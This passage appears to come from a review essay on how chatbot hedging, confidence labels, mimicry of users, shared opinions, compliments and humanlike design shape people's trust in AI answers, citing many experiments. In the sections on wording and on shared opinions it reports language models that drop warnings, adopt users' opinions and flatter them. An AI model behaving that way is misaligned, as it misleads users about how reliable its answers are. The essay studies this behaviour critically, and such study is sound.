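| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| General group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
| General group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |

A first-person hedge reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 8.4 percentage points and of right answers by 3 points. A general hedge reduced acceptance by 15.2 and 11.7 points, respectively. Neither wording could help people tell which hedged answers were wrong, because the researchers had placed the hedges at random.

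The first-person group nevertheless answered 72.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9% for the group whose AI never hedged. They also accepted fewer of the wrong answers that came without a hedge. The occasional hedges may have reminded them that the system could be mistaken, and they reported searching the internet more often after a hedged answer (34.1% of the time) than after an unhedged one (23%). The students with SAM's meaningless inflections could not check in this way because they had only the picture. But people with no AI answered 74.2% of the questions correctly, slightly more than any group that had it.

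The benefit of hedging depends on how often the hedged answers are wrong. If the changes in the table applied generally, a first-person hedge would lead to more good decisions only where the model was right less than about 74% of the time, and the general wording only where it was right less than about 57% of the time. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis, but they show why a model that is usually right should not hedge every answer. Doing so would make users reject more good advice than bad. Hedges that appeared mainly on answers likely to be wrong could work more like SAM's meaningful voice.

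In Kim and colleagues' experiment, having the AI say "I'm not sure", as a person might, did not make it seem more human, but it did make people less willing to depend on the system (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 when the AI never hedged). *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites the experiment among the evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve trust, satisfaction and accuracy. But the hedges in the experiment were not reliable, and accuracy improved while willingness to depend on the system fell.

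### Confidence labels and stronger wording

Chatbots can also show confidence outside the text of an answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one, and most also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a cautious sentence.

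People who saw a sign of high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on a five-point scale, against 3.62 for those who saw a sign of low confidence. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by the same small amount, so wrong answers still seemed fairly accurate to people, although one recommended five times the correct starting dose of a drug. A confidence label that was often wrong could easily have cancelled out people's slight ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

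Differences between the kinds of indicator disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. This is a weak objection to using indicators, because a user who knows the correct answer no longer needs a warning. Even then, trust fell further after a confident error than after a tentative one. An honest warning can therefore make trust more resilient, and it does so for a better reason than a friendly face does.

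Confidence figures are also easy to misunderstand. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others took it as the proportion of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work, a belief that gives people little reason to check the answer themselves.

Some details of a reply can help people judge it better without stating how confident the model is. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. Inconsistencies are an accidental warning, so a model that writes more polished explanations could remove them without becoming more accurate.

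Small changes in wording can greatly affect whether people say they would rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), only 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I would say it's", 88% for "I'm sure it's" and 100% for "I know it's". The paper also found that language models tended not to express uncertainty, and that human raters were biased against answers that expressed it. Developers who train models on such ratings may therefore teach them to leave out warnings that users need.

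## Agents that resemble or imitate the user

People tend to like others who resemble them, which psychologists call similarity-attraction. Donn Byrne studied the effect of shared attitudes in 1961 and of similar personalities in 1967. Designers have tried to produce the same effect with computer characters that have the user's personality, copy the user's movements or way of speaking, or share the user's opinions. The evidence is strongest for shared opinions. In an experiment with GPT-5 and 1,000 people, participants trusted an assistant more and thought it more competent if it argued for their side. Matching an assistant's personality to the user's did not have this effect, and experiments on copying movements have given inconsistent results.

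### Dominant and submissive computers

Bickmore and Cassell suspected that people preferred Rea when its manner resembled their own. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) had already tested a similar idea at Stanford using only text. They used a personality test to classify 48 people as dominant or submissive, then randomly gave each person a dominant or a submissive computer. Everyone worked on the desert survival problem, the task in the teamwork experiment described earlier. Both computers gave the same basic information, but the dominant one made assertions, gave commands, expressed high confidence and always went first, while the submissive one asked questions, made suggestions, expressed low confidence and always went second.

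Participants recognised the two personalities, and on average they rated neither computer as friendlier or more competent. But they rated a computer higher when its personality matched their own, by about 1 standard deviation for competence and 0.6 for friendliness, as calculated from the published test results. They were also more satisfied with the interaction and their own performance. With only 12 people in each combination of user and computer, the true differences may be smaller.

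The higher competence ratings had no basis in the advice, since matching how bossy the user is doesn't improve a computer's advice about deserts. However, the paper reports only questionnaire ratings, so it doesn't show whether people moved their rankings closer to those of a matching computer.

Using an agent's level of confidence to express its personality also has a drawback that the experiment did not measure. In the periscope experiment, a hesitant tone helped people because it identified the doubtful answers. The submissive computer hesitated as part of its character, so its hesitation did not show which answers were doubtful. If an assistant always sounds tentative to match a tentative user, that user can't tell when the assistant has a particular reason for doubt.

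### A head that copied its listener

Bailenson and Yee (2005), in *Digital Chameleons*, tested imitation instead of personality. The title refers to the "chameleon effect", in which people think more favourably of someone who subtly mimics them, even if they don't notice the mimicry. Jarrett (2005), in *Mimicry the best form of flattery for computers too*, describes the procedure. Sixty-nine students wore virtual reality helmets and saw the head and shoulders of a digital character, which spoke for 195 seconds about a proposed campus security policy. For half of the students, the character repeated their own head movements four seconds later. For the others, it repeated the previous participant's movements, so both groups saw natural human movement.

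Students whose movements the character copied rated it more persuasive and likeable. Hale and Hamilton (2016) add in *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations* that the scale for these impressions also covered how knowledgeable and sincere the character seemed. Copying someone's nods is not evidence of knowing about campus security, so any higher rating for knowledge was unwarranted.

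Eight students noticed the mimicry, and Bailenson and Yee excluded them from the analysis. If half of the 69 students had the mimicking character, those eight were nearly a quarter of that group. The other group had no mimicry to notice, so the researchers removed observant people from only one group. This undermines the random assignment that made the groups comparable.

If mimicry had no effect, but the eight excluded participants were suspicious people who would have rated any character one standard deviation below average, removing them would raise the mimicry group's average by about 0.3 standard deviations. With roughly 27 people left in one group and 34 in the other, a difference would need to be about 0.5 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The exclusions alone probably did not produce the result, but they could account for a good part of it. They could also have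 made a real effect look smaller, if observant people tended to like the character.

The exclusions also limit Bailenson and Yee's conclusion that mimicry worked although participants could not detect it. The researchers had removed the students who did detect it, so the conclusion applies only to those who remained. A company using the technique could not remove the customers who noticed, and some of them might feel manipulated.

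In *Detecting digital chameleons* (Bailenson, Yee and colleagues, 2008), people were more likely to notice a character copying them when it mirrored their head movements than when it copied them in other ways. In another experiment in the same paper, pairs of people tried to tell each other from a computer using only one kind of movement. When the computer copied them, they did worse than chance, which means they tended to mistake it for the other person.

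### Later tests of mimicry

Other researchers found weaker or less consistent effects. According to Hale and Hamilton, Vrijsen and colleagues used the same method with women and reported a benefit that fell just short of significance among those without social anxiety. In *Trusting digital chameleons*, Verberne, Ham and colleagues (2013) measured reliance as well as opinions, using an investment game and a car route-planning game. Participants liked and trusted the mimicking character more in the route game but not in the investment game. Hale and Hamilton say the benefit appeared with one character but not another, so the difference between the games may not explain the mixed results.

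Hale and Hamilton then ran two experiments in which participants took turns describing photographs with a life-sized virtual woman. Some of the women mirrored the participant's head and torso movements, while others followed recorded movements. Every participant met both kinds. This design avoids much of the problem in the 2005 study, because excluding someone who noticed the mimicry removes that person's ratings of both kinds.

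The first experiment compared mimicry delays of one and three seconds. At one second, 11 of 36 people noticed the mimicry, and at three seconds only one of 26 did. Among the 50 who did not notice, the average rating of rapport was 0.69 for the mimicking characters and 0.63 for the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rapport was the only one of eight ratings to differ significantly, and with that many ratings there is a fair chance that one will differ by luck.

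For the second experiment, Hale and Hamilton registered their analysis in advance and used the three-second delay. They tested 40 people from Europe or East Asia with two European-looking and two East Asian-looking characters. Participants also walked through a virtual maze in which they could approach a character and follow its advice. The table averages the results for the two groups of characters.

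| Outcome (0–1) | Mimicking characters | Other characters | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.69 | 0.66 | .13 |
| Rapport | 0.71 | 0.70 | .31 |
| Stated trust | 0.69 | 0.66 | .06 |
| How often people approached the character | 0.83 | 0.82 | .67 |
| How often people followed its advice | 0.63 | 0.63 | .85 |

None of the differences was significant, and it made no difference whether the character appeared to be from the participant's own region. The difference in stated trust came closest to significance, while people followed both kinds of character equally often. The experiment had enough participants to detect an effect as large as the one in the first experiment, but not a much smaller one. Hale and Hamilton concluded that their earlier result may have been a false positive.

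They also considered the objection that their characters lacked other behaviour that accompanies mimicry between people, such as nodding and changes of expression. That might explain why mimicry had no clear effect here, even if it works between people. But it also means that copying head and torso movements alone is not enough to make people trust a character. *Using mimicry of body movements by a virtual agent*, a study of people with and without schizophrenia, found a similarly inconsistent benefit. Participants felt more comfortable with a mimicking character on one of three questions, but were no more willing to interact with it again.

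### Copying the way people speak

Most language-model assistants cannot copy a user's head movements, but they can imitate a user's style of speech. Ungruh, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Insights From a Study on Subtle Mimicry in Human-Agent Interaction*, had 48 people interview a virtual agent about subjects such as music and food. Most preferred an agent whose formality matched that of their questions. The researchers also expected other benefits from matching, including stronger rapport and a more humanlike impression, but did not find them. However, the participants read their questions from a script, and only three described their usual speech as formal, so in the formal interviews the agent was matching the script more than the person.

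Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, tested mimicry in free conversation. They asked 162 people to chat for ten minutes with a companion chatbot that either kept a fixed style or adjusted its use of small words, such as pronouns and articles, to match the user's after every turn. Among people, similar use of these words is associated with rapport. The chatbot that adjusted its style matched users' language better over time, but users found it less satisfying and less adaptive than the one with the fixed style. Brandt and Wang suggest that the constant changes made its character seem unstable. The result may therefore depend on how abruptly this system changed its style, and a slower adjustment might do better.

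### Shared opinions and shared personality

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, tested two kinds of similarity in one experiment. They recruited 1,000 people in the United Kingdom, measured how extroverted they were, and asked their opinion on one of five topics: quotas for women in leadership, space exploration, taxes on the rich, research on animals, or limits on hate speech. Each person then discussed the topic for three to five minutes with GPT-5. The researchers instructed the model to be extroverted or introverted and to argue for or against the proposal, choosing both at random.

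Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 on several scales, including a trust scale with items such as "The chatbot is reliable". The table shows how much the average rating changed for each point closer a participant was to the assistant on a five-point scale of opinion or extroversion. A positive number supports similarity-attraction. The paper labels these figures as correlations, but they closely match the slopes in its regression tables.

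| Rating | Shared opinion, assistant in favour | Shared opinion, assistant against | Shared introversion | Shared extroversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | +0.23 | +0.20 | −0.18 | Not significant |
| Trust | +0.29 | +0.24 | −0.19 | Not significant |
| Satisfaction | +0.22 | +0.14 | −0.24 | Not significant |
| Persuasiveness | +0.27 | +0.25 | Not significant | Not significant |

People gave an assistant higher ratings on every measure when its opinion matched theirs. For an assistant that argued in favour, the predicted trust rating is 3.66 from someone one point to the favourable side of neutral and 3.08 from someone one point to the opposing side. The gap is noticeable, but opinions explained only about 5% of the variation in trust.

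Matching the assistant's personality to the user's did not help. Introverts and extroverts rated the extroverted assistant about equally, and introverts rated the introverted assistant lower than extroverts did. Eder and colleagues suggest that two quiet partners struggle to keep a conversation going, so an introvert may prefer an assistant that takes the lead. Alternatively, people may have become used to outgoing assistants. Participants found the extroverted version warmer than the introverted one (3.42 against 3.03) but trusted the two about equally (3.42 against 3.37).

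The 1995 result may still hold despite these findings, because extroversion and dominance are different traits. Eder and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Ruijten in which dominant people again preferred a dominant system and submissive people a submissive one. But matching did not make the system more persuasive in that experiment. A user who chooses an assistant with a similar personality may therefore enjoy using it more without being more likely to follow its advice.

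### Did agreement persuade people?

People called an assistant more persuasive when it already agreed with them, so their judgments are a poor test of persuasion. Eder and colleagues also measured opinions before and after the chat. On average, people moved about 0.2 points towards the assistant's side, whatever its personality. The table, calculated from the paper's regression, shows the expected change for people with different starting opinions. A positive number means they became more favourable to the proposal.

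| Opinion before the chat | Assistant argued in favour | Assistant argued against |
|---|---|---|
| One point in favour | 0.00 | −0.32 |
| Neutral | +0.19 | −0.21 |
| One point against | +0.38 | −0.11 |

People's opinions shifted more when the assistant disagreed with them. Eder and colleagues suggest that language models may be unusually good at persuading people who disagree. Another possible explanation is regression to the mean, since people who express a strong opinion on one questionnaire tend to express a slightly milder one on the next, even if nothing has happened in between. If people one point from neutral would have drifted back by 0.15 points without any discussion, agreement and disagreement would have moved them by similar amounts. The experiment had no group that skipped the discussion, so it can't separate these explanations. Rathje and colleagues included a control group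 in their study of sycophancy and found that agreeable chatbots made opinions more extreme.

The finding that people misjudge what persuades them holds either way. It is also a reason to be cautious about the 2005 study, in which students rated the mimicking character as more persuasive.

### Agreement with and without compliments

GPT-5 often shared the user's opinion and also praised the user. In one published conversation, the assistant responded to the user's points with "Exactly!" and "I'm with you!" Some of the extra trust may therefore have come from approval rather than from the shared opinion, as in the experiments on sycophancy.

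In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a language model. The model either moved towards their opinion or stayed balanced, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral. When the tone was neutral, moving towards the user's opinion made the model seem more authentic and increased trust. When the tone was complimentary, it reduced both. People apparently became suspicious of a model that both agreed with them and flattered them. Cheng and colleagues found weaker evidence of the same pattern, with sycophancy improving an adviser's perceived integrity less when the wording was warm. Removing the compliments from an assistant that adopts its users' opinions could therefore make people trust it more.

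An assistant can share users' opinions without being programmed to. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes research by Törnberg and Schimmel in which models showed less liberal bias when the user was identified as conservative. It attributes this kind of adjustment to training on human preferences, which teaches models to agree with what users say they believe.

Shared opinions matter less in some tasks. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports two experiments in which chatbots with assigned political positions checked news headlines. The chatbots changed people's trust in both true and false headlines, whether or not they shared the user's politics. A chatbot's political distance from the user mattered only when the headline was also politically distant from the user. People may care less about who they are talking to when they want a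 particular fact checked than when they are debating a policy.

### Why agreement is a poor test of accuracy

Eder and colleagues randomly assigned whether an assistant argued for or against a proposal, and supporters and opponents of the proposal met the same assistants. Supporters rated the assistant that argued in favour as more competent than opponents did, while opponents gave higher competence ratings than supporters to the one that argued against. The ratings therefore depended partly on participants' own opinions. The experiment could not measure over-reliance, because the topics had no agreed answers and nobody had to act on the assistant's advice.

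It can be reasonable to trust an adviser more for agreeing. Suppose a user answers 70% of yes/no questions correctly. A good adviser who is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the user's, will agree with the user on 62% of the questions (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). An adviser who guesses will agree on 50%. Each agreement is therefore weak evidence that the adviser is good, and ten in a row multiply the odds that the adviser is good rather than guessing by about 8.6.

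This reasoning fails if the adviser takes its opinions from the user. Such an adviser agrees on all ten questions, so it looks better than the good adviser, who would on average disagree on about four. But it is right only 70% of the time and wrong on exactly the questions the user gets wrong, so the user would do just as well without it.

Users learn to correct this mistake through experience only if they find out which answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed some of them with a language model. One version of the model always argued for the right answer and another always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the accurate model persuaded them 67% of the time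 and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people did not learn to distrust a model that was wrong every time.

Jones and colleagues did not test models that adopted the user's opinion, but the same obstacle applies to them, probably more strongly. When a model argues for a wrong answer and the user disagrees, the disagreement gives the user a reason to check. That reason is missing when the model repeats the user's own mistake, and on questions such as whether to spend more on space exploration, the user will not later learn a correct answer that reveals it.

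## Chatbots made more humanlike: ten countries and false health advice

Agreeing with users is one way to win their trust. Developers can also try making a chatbot seem more human, for example with a name, a casual style or a warmer manner. In an experiment with 2,400 people in six countries, changes like these made a chatbot seem more human, but people entrusted no more money to it. In a smaller experiment, people found false health information more credible when it came from a more conversational chatbot. The difference is more likely to come from the kinds of trust the experiments measured, or from how much they changed the chatbot's manner, than from the seriousness of the subject.

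### What earlier research predicted

Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch combined 78 studies of robots, with about 6,000 participants. According to *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024), the combined studies showed that humanlike design had a medium-sized positive effect on people's responses to robots, including trust. Roesler was more cautious in a press release on the German science news service idw, where she said some findings suggest the benefits are "not ubiquitous".

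*Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (Blut, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combined data from 108 samples, totalling 11,053 people who had dealt with service robots, chatbots and other AI. Those who saw the machine as more humanlike were more inclined to use it (a correlation of 0.35) and trusted it slightly more (a correlation of 0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation in trust). The study measured how humanlike customers thought a machine was, not how humanlike its designers had made it, so the correlation with trust may arise partly because people who already trust chatbots see them as more human.

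The difference between design and perception matters because an experiment can change people's impression of a machine without changing their trust in it. Haresamudram and colleagues showed people videos of a robot or a smart speaker, with voices at four levels of humanlikeness. Body and voice both affected how human the machine seemed, but neither significantly affected trust.

### Everyday conversations in ten countries

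*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots in live conversation and outside the usual Western samples. In the first study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes. The chatbot kept to everyday subjects such as food and was instructed not to claim to be human.

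Afterwards, 68% of participants rated the chatbot as somewhat or completely humanlike. The average rating was 3.98 out of 5 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Three-quarters rated the chatbot as conscious, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when the researchers asked them to explain in their own words what had made it seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% its understanding of their point of view, and 22% the speed of its replies.

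A language model sorted these explanations, and it matched human coders only moderately well, so the percentages are approximate. Still, the contrast suggests that a questionnaire can draw out opinions about machine consciousness that few people would raise unprompted.

### Four versions of one chatbot

For the second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used these explanations to design four versions of the chatbot. They varied its presentation and its sociability separately, as the table shows, and about 600 people used each combination. The participants came from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil, and all knew they were talking to a language model.

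| | Less humanlike | More humanlike |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Robot emoji, neutral tone, quick and consistent replies | Human emoji, a local name such as Alex, informal language, replies of varying speed and length |
| Sociability | Factual and focused on the task | Warm and empathetic, with follow-up questions and a style adapted to the user |

On a five-point scale of humanlikeness, the version with both changes scored 0.386 points higher than the version with neither. Changing only the presentation raised the score by 0.204 points and changing only the sociability raised it by 0.181, so the combined effect was about the sum of the two. Ratings of the chatbot's intelligence and competence did not change significantly.

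People also sent 0.25 standard deviations more messages to the most humanlike version. Part of this increase may have come from the sociable chatbot's follow-up questions, which invite replies.

Participants then played a trust game with the chatbot, starting with 100 points worth real money. The researchers tripled any points participants handed over. A participant who handed over 40 points would keep 60, and the chatbot would receive 120. The participant would finish with 120 points if the chatbot returned half, or 60 if it returned nothing.

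People entrusted almost exactly the same amount to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike one. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, and an equivalence test, which checks whether any difference is small enough to ignore, ruled out an effect as large as 0.20. Self-reported trust did not change significantly either.

This result is hard to reconcile with the medium-sized effect that Roesler and colleagues found for robots, but it is compatible with the correlation of 0.19 in the service research. Judging by the spread of ratings in the first study, the most humanlike version raised perceived humanlikeness by about 0.3 standard deviations. If seeing a chatbot as humanlike causes people to trust it, and the correlation measures the strength of that effect, trust would rise by only about 0.06 standard deviations, too little for even this large experiment to detect reliably.

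The rules also made it hard for a friendly manner to increase trust, because the researchers told participants that the chatbot was trying to maximise its own points. Anyone who believed this had good reason to hand over nothing, however pleasant the conversation had been.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that humanlike design did not produce the feared over-trust in non-sensitive conversations. This conclusion is too strong, because they did not test whether people accepted wrong answers. The chats were also short and text-only. All four versions ran on the same 2024 model, which converses fluently by default, so even the least humanlike version may have seemed fairly human. The researchers excluded about a third of participants, mostly for failing an attention check, and a friendly manner may influence inattentive users most.

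Three of the four researchers work for Google, which sells chatbots, and the fourth did the research while at Google. According to the paper, the company had no role in the design or analysis. The researchers wrote an analysis plan for the second study in advance but never formally registered it because of an upload problem. They have published their data and code, so others can check the main result.

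### Brazil and Japan

The average across six countries could hide opposite effects in individual countries. In Brazil, humanlike design made people more inclined to use the chatbot again, see it as a friend and say they trusted it. In Japan, the version that was more humanlike only in presentation lowered all three ratings. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may know humanlike machines well enough to notice when one seems inauthentic.

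The researchers call these results exploratory, with good reason. Each country had only about 100 people per version, enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.40 standard deviations but not a much smaller one. The analysis also compared three humanlike versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, making 108 comparisons. If humanlike design had no effect anywhere, about five of these would still be statistically significant by chance.

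The effects on trust in Brazil and Japan also appeared in what people said, not in how much money they handed over. The paper's broader conclusion that culture determines the effects of humanlike design therefore needs a replication that specifies the countries and the expected differences in advance. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that a result from American users applies everywhere.

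### False health advice

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) tested whether a conversational style makes people believe false information. They told 477 participants that the task was to help test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent the assistant one prompt from a list, received incorrect information and rated its credibility, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

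People found the information more credible when the assistant was highly conversational. McVerry reports the direction of this effect but not its size, and the result does not show that most people believed the claim about ginger. The claim was false, and a patient who gave up chemotherapy for ginger could die. Any extra belief in it was misplaced, so this is a more direct test of misplaced trust than the investment game.

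The experiment could not fully test calibration because the assistant never gave correct information. A conversational style might have made true claims more credible too, by the same amount or more.

It is also uncertain why the style worked. Liao and Sundar think it suppressed a "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. In an earlier conference abstract, which reported the same number of participants, they instead attributed the effect to users' sense that they were dealing with a social being. Both explanations are plausible, but an assistant's ability to detect emotions or seem like a social being is not a good reason to believe its claims about cancer, such as that ginger shrinks tumours.

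### Did the stakes make the difference?

Health is more serious than favourite foods, so people might rely more on an adviser's manner when a decision worries them. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not apply to medical or financial advice.

Research on financial advice gives this explanation little support. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, the name David or a code such as "bot#156", and a humanlike or machine-like conversational style. None of these features, alone or in combination, significantly affected people's trust in its competence or their emotional trust in it.

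Reani and colleagues nevertheless state in their abstract that anthropomorphism reduced perceived risk by increasing trust. They base this on correlations. People who thought the chatbot more humanlike also trusted it more, but the features assigned at random did not produce a significant difference in trust. As in the service research, trusting people may have seen the chatbot as more humanlike.

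*The Importance of Distrust in Trusting Digital Worker Chatbots* compared a human accountant with an avatar, but its results are harder to interpret. Participants watched a one-minute video of one or the other, then imagined needing tax advice after losing $60,000. The avatar seemed less human to them, and average trust ratings for the two differed, but the statistical analysis showed no direct effect of the avatar on trust. The avatar also introduced itself as a digital worker, so the videos differed in more than appearance.

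Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, describe another study of financial advice, in which Takayanagi and colleagues found that people trusted an extroverted language-model adviser more even though its guidance was worse. Reani and colleagues also studied financial advice but got a different result, so high stakes do not seem to be enough to make people trust a humanlike adviser. Participants in Reani and colleagues' experiment did not invest their own savings, and those in Liao and Sundar's were testing an assistant, not seeking treatment. With real money or health at stake, people might behave differently.

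### Believing an answer or handing over money

Participants also had different tasks in the two main experiments. Handing over points required them to expect generosity from a chatbot with selfish aims, while believing a health claim only required them to accept what the assistant had written. A conversational style might make an answer sound plausible without making a chatbot seem generous.

Yazan and colleagues tested whether people accepted a chatbot's answers when little was at stake. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that got three of them wrong. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot told some participants it was the *Anopheles* mosquito.

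Half of the participants used a neutral chatbot and half used a warm one. The researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral one's answers so that only the style would differ. It opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional language, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further.

When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would choose its answer (p = .030). Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral version would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one. The questions were trivia worth ten pence each, so a friendly style may influence people even when the stakes are low.

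Yazan and colleagues emphasise the wrong answers because only that result was statistically significant. But warmth also nearly doubled the odds of accepting right answers (p = .057), and that estimate is almost the same size as the one for wrong answers. The warm style seems to have made people more willing to accept any answer, as the friendlier persona did in the worked example at the start. It did not significantly change how many questions they got right. One reason is that each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

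The evidence is tentative. When the researchers analysed right and wrong answers together, the effect of warmth on agreement was not significant (p = .077). They also adjusted for opinions people gave after seeing the chatbot's answer, such as how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. If warmth changed those opinions, the adjustment could have distorted the result.

Even so, style mattered in both experiments where participants judged particular false answers. This supports the idea that belief in a claim is easier to influence than willingness to hand over money. The idea fits less well with a finding by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, who also asked whether people trusted the chatbot's information to be correct and found no significant overall increase in stated trust. People's general opinion of a chatbot after a conversation about cooking may be less sensitive to style than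 their judgement of a specific claim, but nobody has compared the two directly.

### How much the chatbot's manner changed

The experiments differed in how they made chatbots more humanlike, and some of the changes were slight. In the financial experiment, conversational style had the largest effect on how human the chatbot seemed, while a human name had almost none. Adding only a name may therefore leave trust unchanged because users hardly notice the difference.

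The table shows how much each experiment changed people's impressions, as a share of the rating scale's full range. It includes the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues on warmth and competence. All the figures are for perceived humanlikeness except the one for Yazan and colleagues, which is for perceived warmth.

| Experiment | Change in impression | Effect on trust or reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | 10% | No change in money entrusted |
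| Reani and colleagues | 10% | No significant change in stated trust |
| Yazan and colleagues | 15% | More agreement with wrong answers |
| Kadambi and colleagues | 22% | Stated trust rose by 0.60 points out of 7 |

The experiments that changed people's impressions most were the ones that found an effect. This could explain why warmth raised stated trust in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment but humanlike features did not in the financial one. The difference between believing claims and handing over money cannot explain that contrast. However, four experiments with different scales and tasks are too few to establish a trend.

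Sundar told McVerry that conversational answers seem tailored to the user's question. If so, people may have believed the health assistant because its replies seemed more relevant, not because it seemed more like a person. In the ten-country research, by contrast, the humanlike versions seemed no more competent than the plain one, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think is why trust did not rise.

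The 2026 review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* found a similar division between design and perception. Of its 33 studies, published from 2023 to mid-2025, only five concerned humanlike design. Four were the controlled experiments, mentioned earlier, that found no consistent effect on trust. In one of them, describing an adviser as more human affected whether people took its advice only when the researchers controlled for how competent it seemed. The fifth surveyed people who already used a voice assistant and found that those who saw it as more humanlike trusted its integrity more.

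In another of the four experiments, warmth built more trust than competence when the chatbot was humanlike, but competence built more when it was machine-like. A chatbot's friendliness may therefore matter more if users already think of it as a person. We can't tell from the review whether people's actions follow the same pattern as their opinions, because 24 of its 33 studies measured trust only by self-report.

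I think the stakes are the weakest of the three explanations. The other two, the strength of the change in manner and the kind of trust measured, fit the evidence better, and both could be right. A researcher could separate their effects by making a chatbot either slightly or much more humanlike, then measuring how much money people entrust to it and which of its true and false claims they believe.

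### Giving people a way to check

Liao and Sundar also tested ways to protect people from false answers. Some participants had no way to verify what the assistant told them. Others saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. The rest had a button that let them check whether evidence supported the assistant's answer. Some of them had to click it before they could continue, while for others it was optional.

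The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and they were also less likely to accept false claims. When clicking was optional, nearly half clicked. Those people may have been more sceptical from the start, so their lower trust is weak evidence that checking reduces trust. The group required to click provides better evidence because it included people who would not have checked by choice.

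Every answer in the experiment was false, so lower trust was always an improvement. A button that made people doubt everything would have looked just as effective. Similarly, a general warning icon doesn't help people decide which answers to doubt, unlike the informative tone of voice in the periscope experiment. A required check might also become less useful with repetition if people learn to click through it without reading.

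Yazan and colleagues let people check a chatbot's answers as much as they liked. They put a search button beside each question and, with permission, used a browser extension to record the pages participants opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Neither the accuracy of the chatbot's answers nor its warmth had a detectable effect on whether people checked. Checking seemed to be a personal habit, and people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open another source. The recording and the search button may have led people to check more than they would at home.

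People who checked with other AI tools tended to answer more accurately, but those who checked ordinary websites did not. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions on which online sources conflict or can lead to mistakes, so a quick search could easily have produced another wrong answer.

Participants who thought a question was too difficult for the chatbot did better when it was wrong but worse when it was right, so suspicion was not a good substitute for checking. Those who said they knew more about AI and chatbots also did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong, but they did not do significantly worse on those it got right.

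## When users or operators choose the persona

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the character each person met. In everyday products, users and operators often choose it. People who disliked Clippy, the paperclip in Microsoft Office, could replace it with a dog, and ChatGPT users can choose among several personalities. Letting learners choose their on-screen tutor has not reliably helped them learn or made them like a lesson more. Operators' choices seem to matter more. In two experiments, people trusted a customer service agent more when it looked like a celebrity, although it performed no better.

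### Clippy's looks and its interruptions

Clippy was the default character of the Office Assistant, which Microsoft introduced in Office 97 for people who found the software too complicated. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, writes in *042. Clippy, The F*cking Clown* that the designers wanted to imitate the colleague in every office who knows the software and helps everyone else. The Assistant answered questions typed in ordinary language and used a statistical model of users' recent actions to guess when they needed help.

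Everyone at Microsoft had an opinion about the character, so the company offered a gallery that included a dog, a cat, a smiling dot and a plain Office logo. Nass and Reeves, who advised the designers, thought the choice mattered less than the sales staff believed. Sinofsky mainly regrets that when someone typed "Dear" and a name and pressed return, the Assistant interrupted to say that they seemed to be writing a letter. Users who accepted its help got a complicated set of options and left most of them unused. Switching from the paperclip to the dog did not change the rule that triggered this offer.

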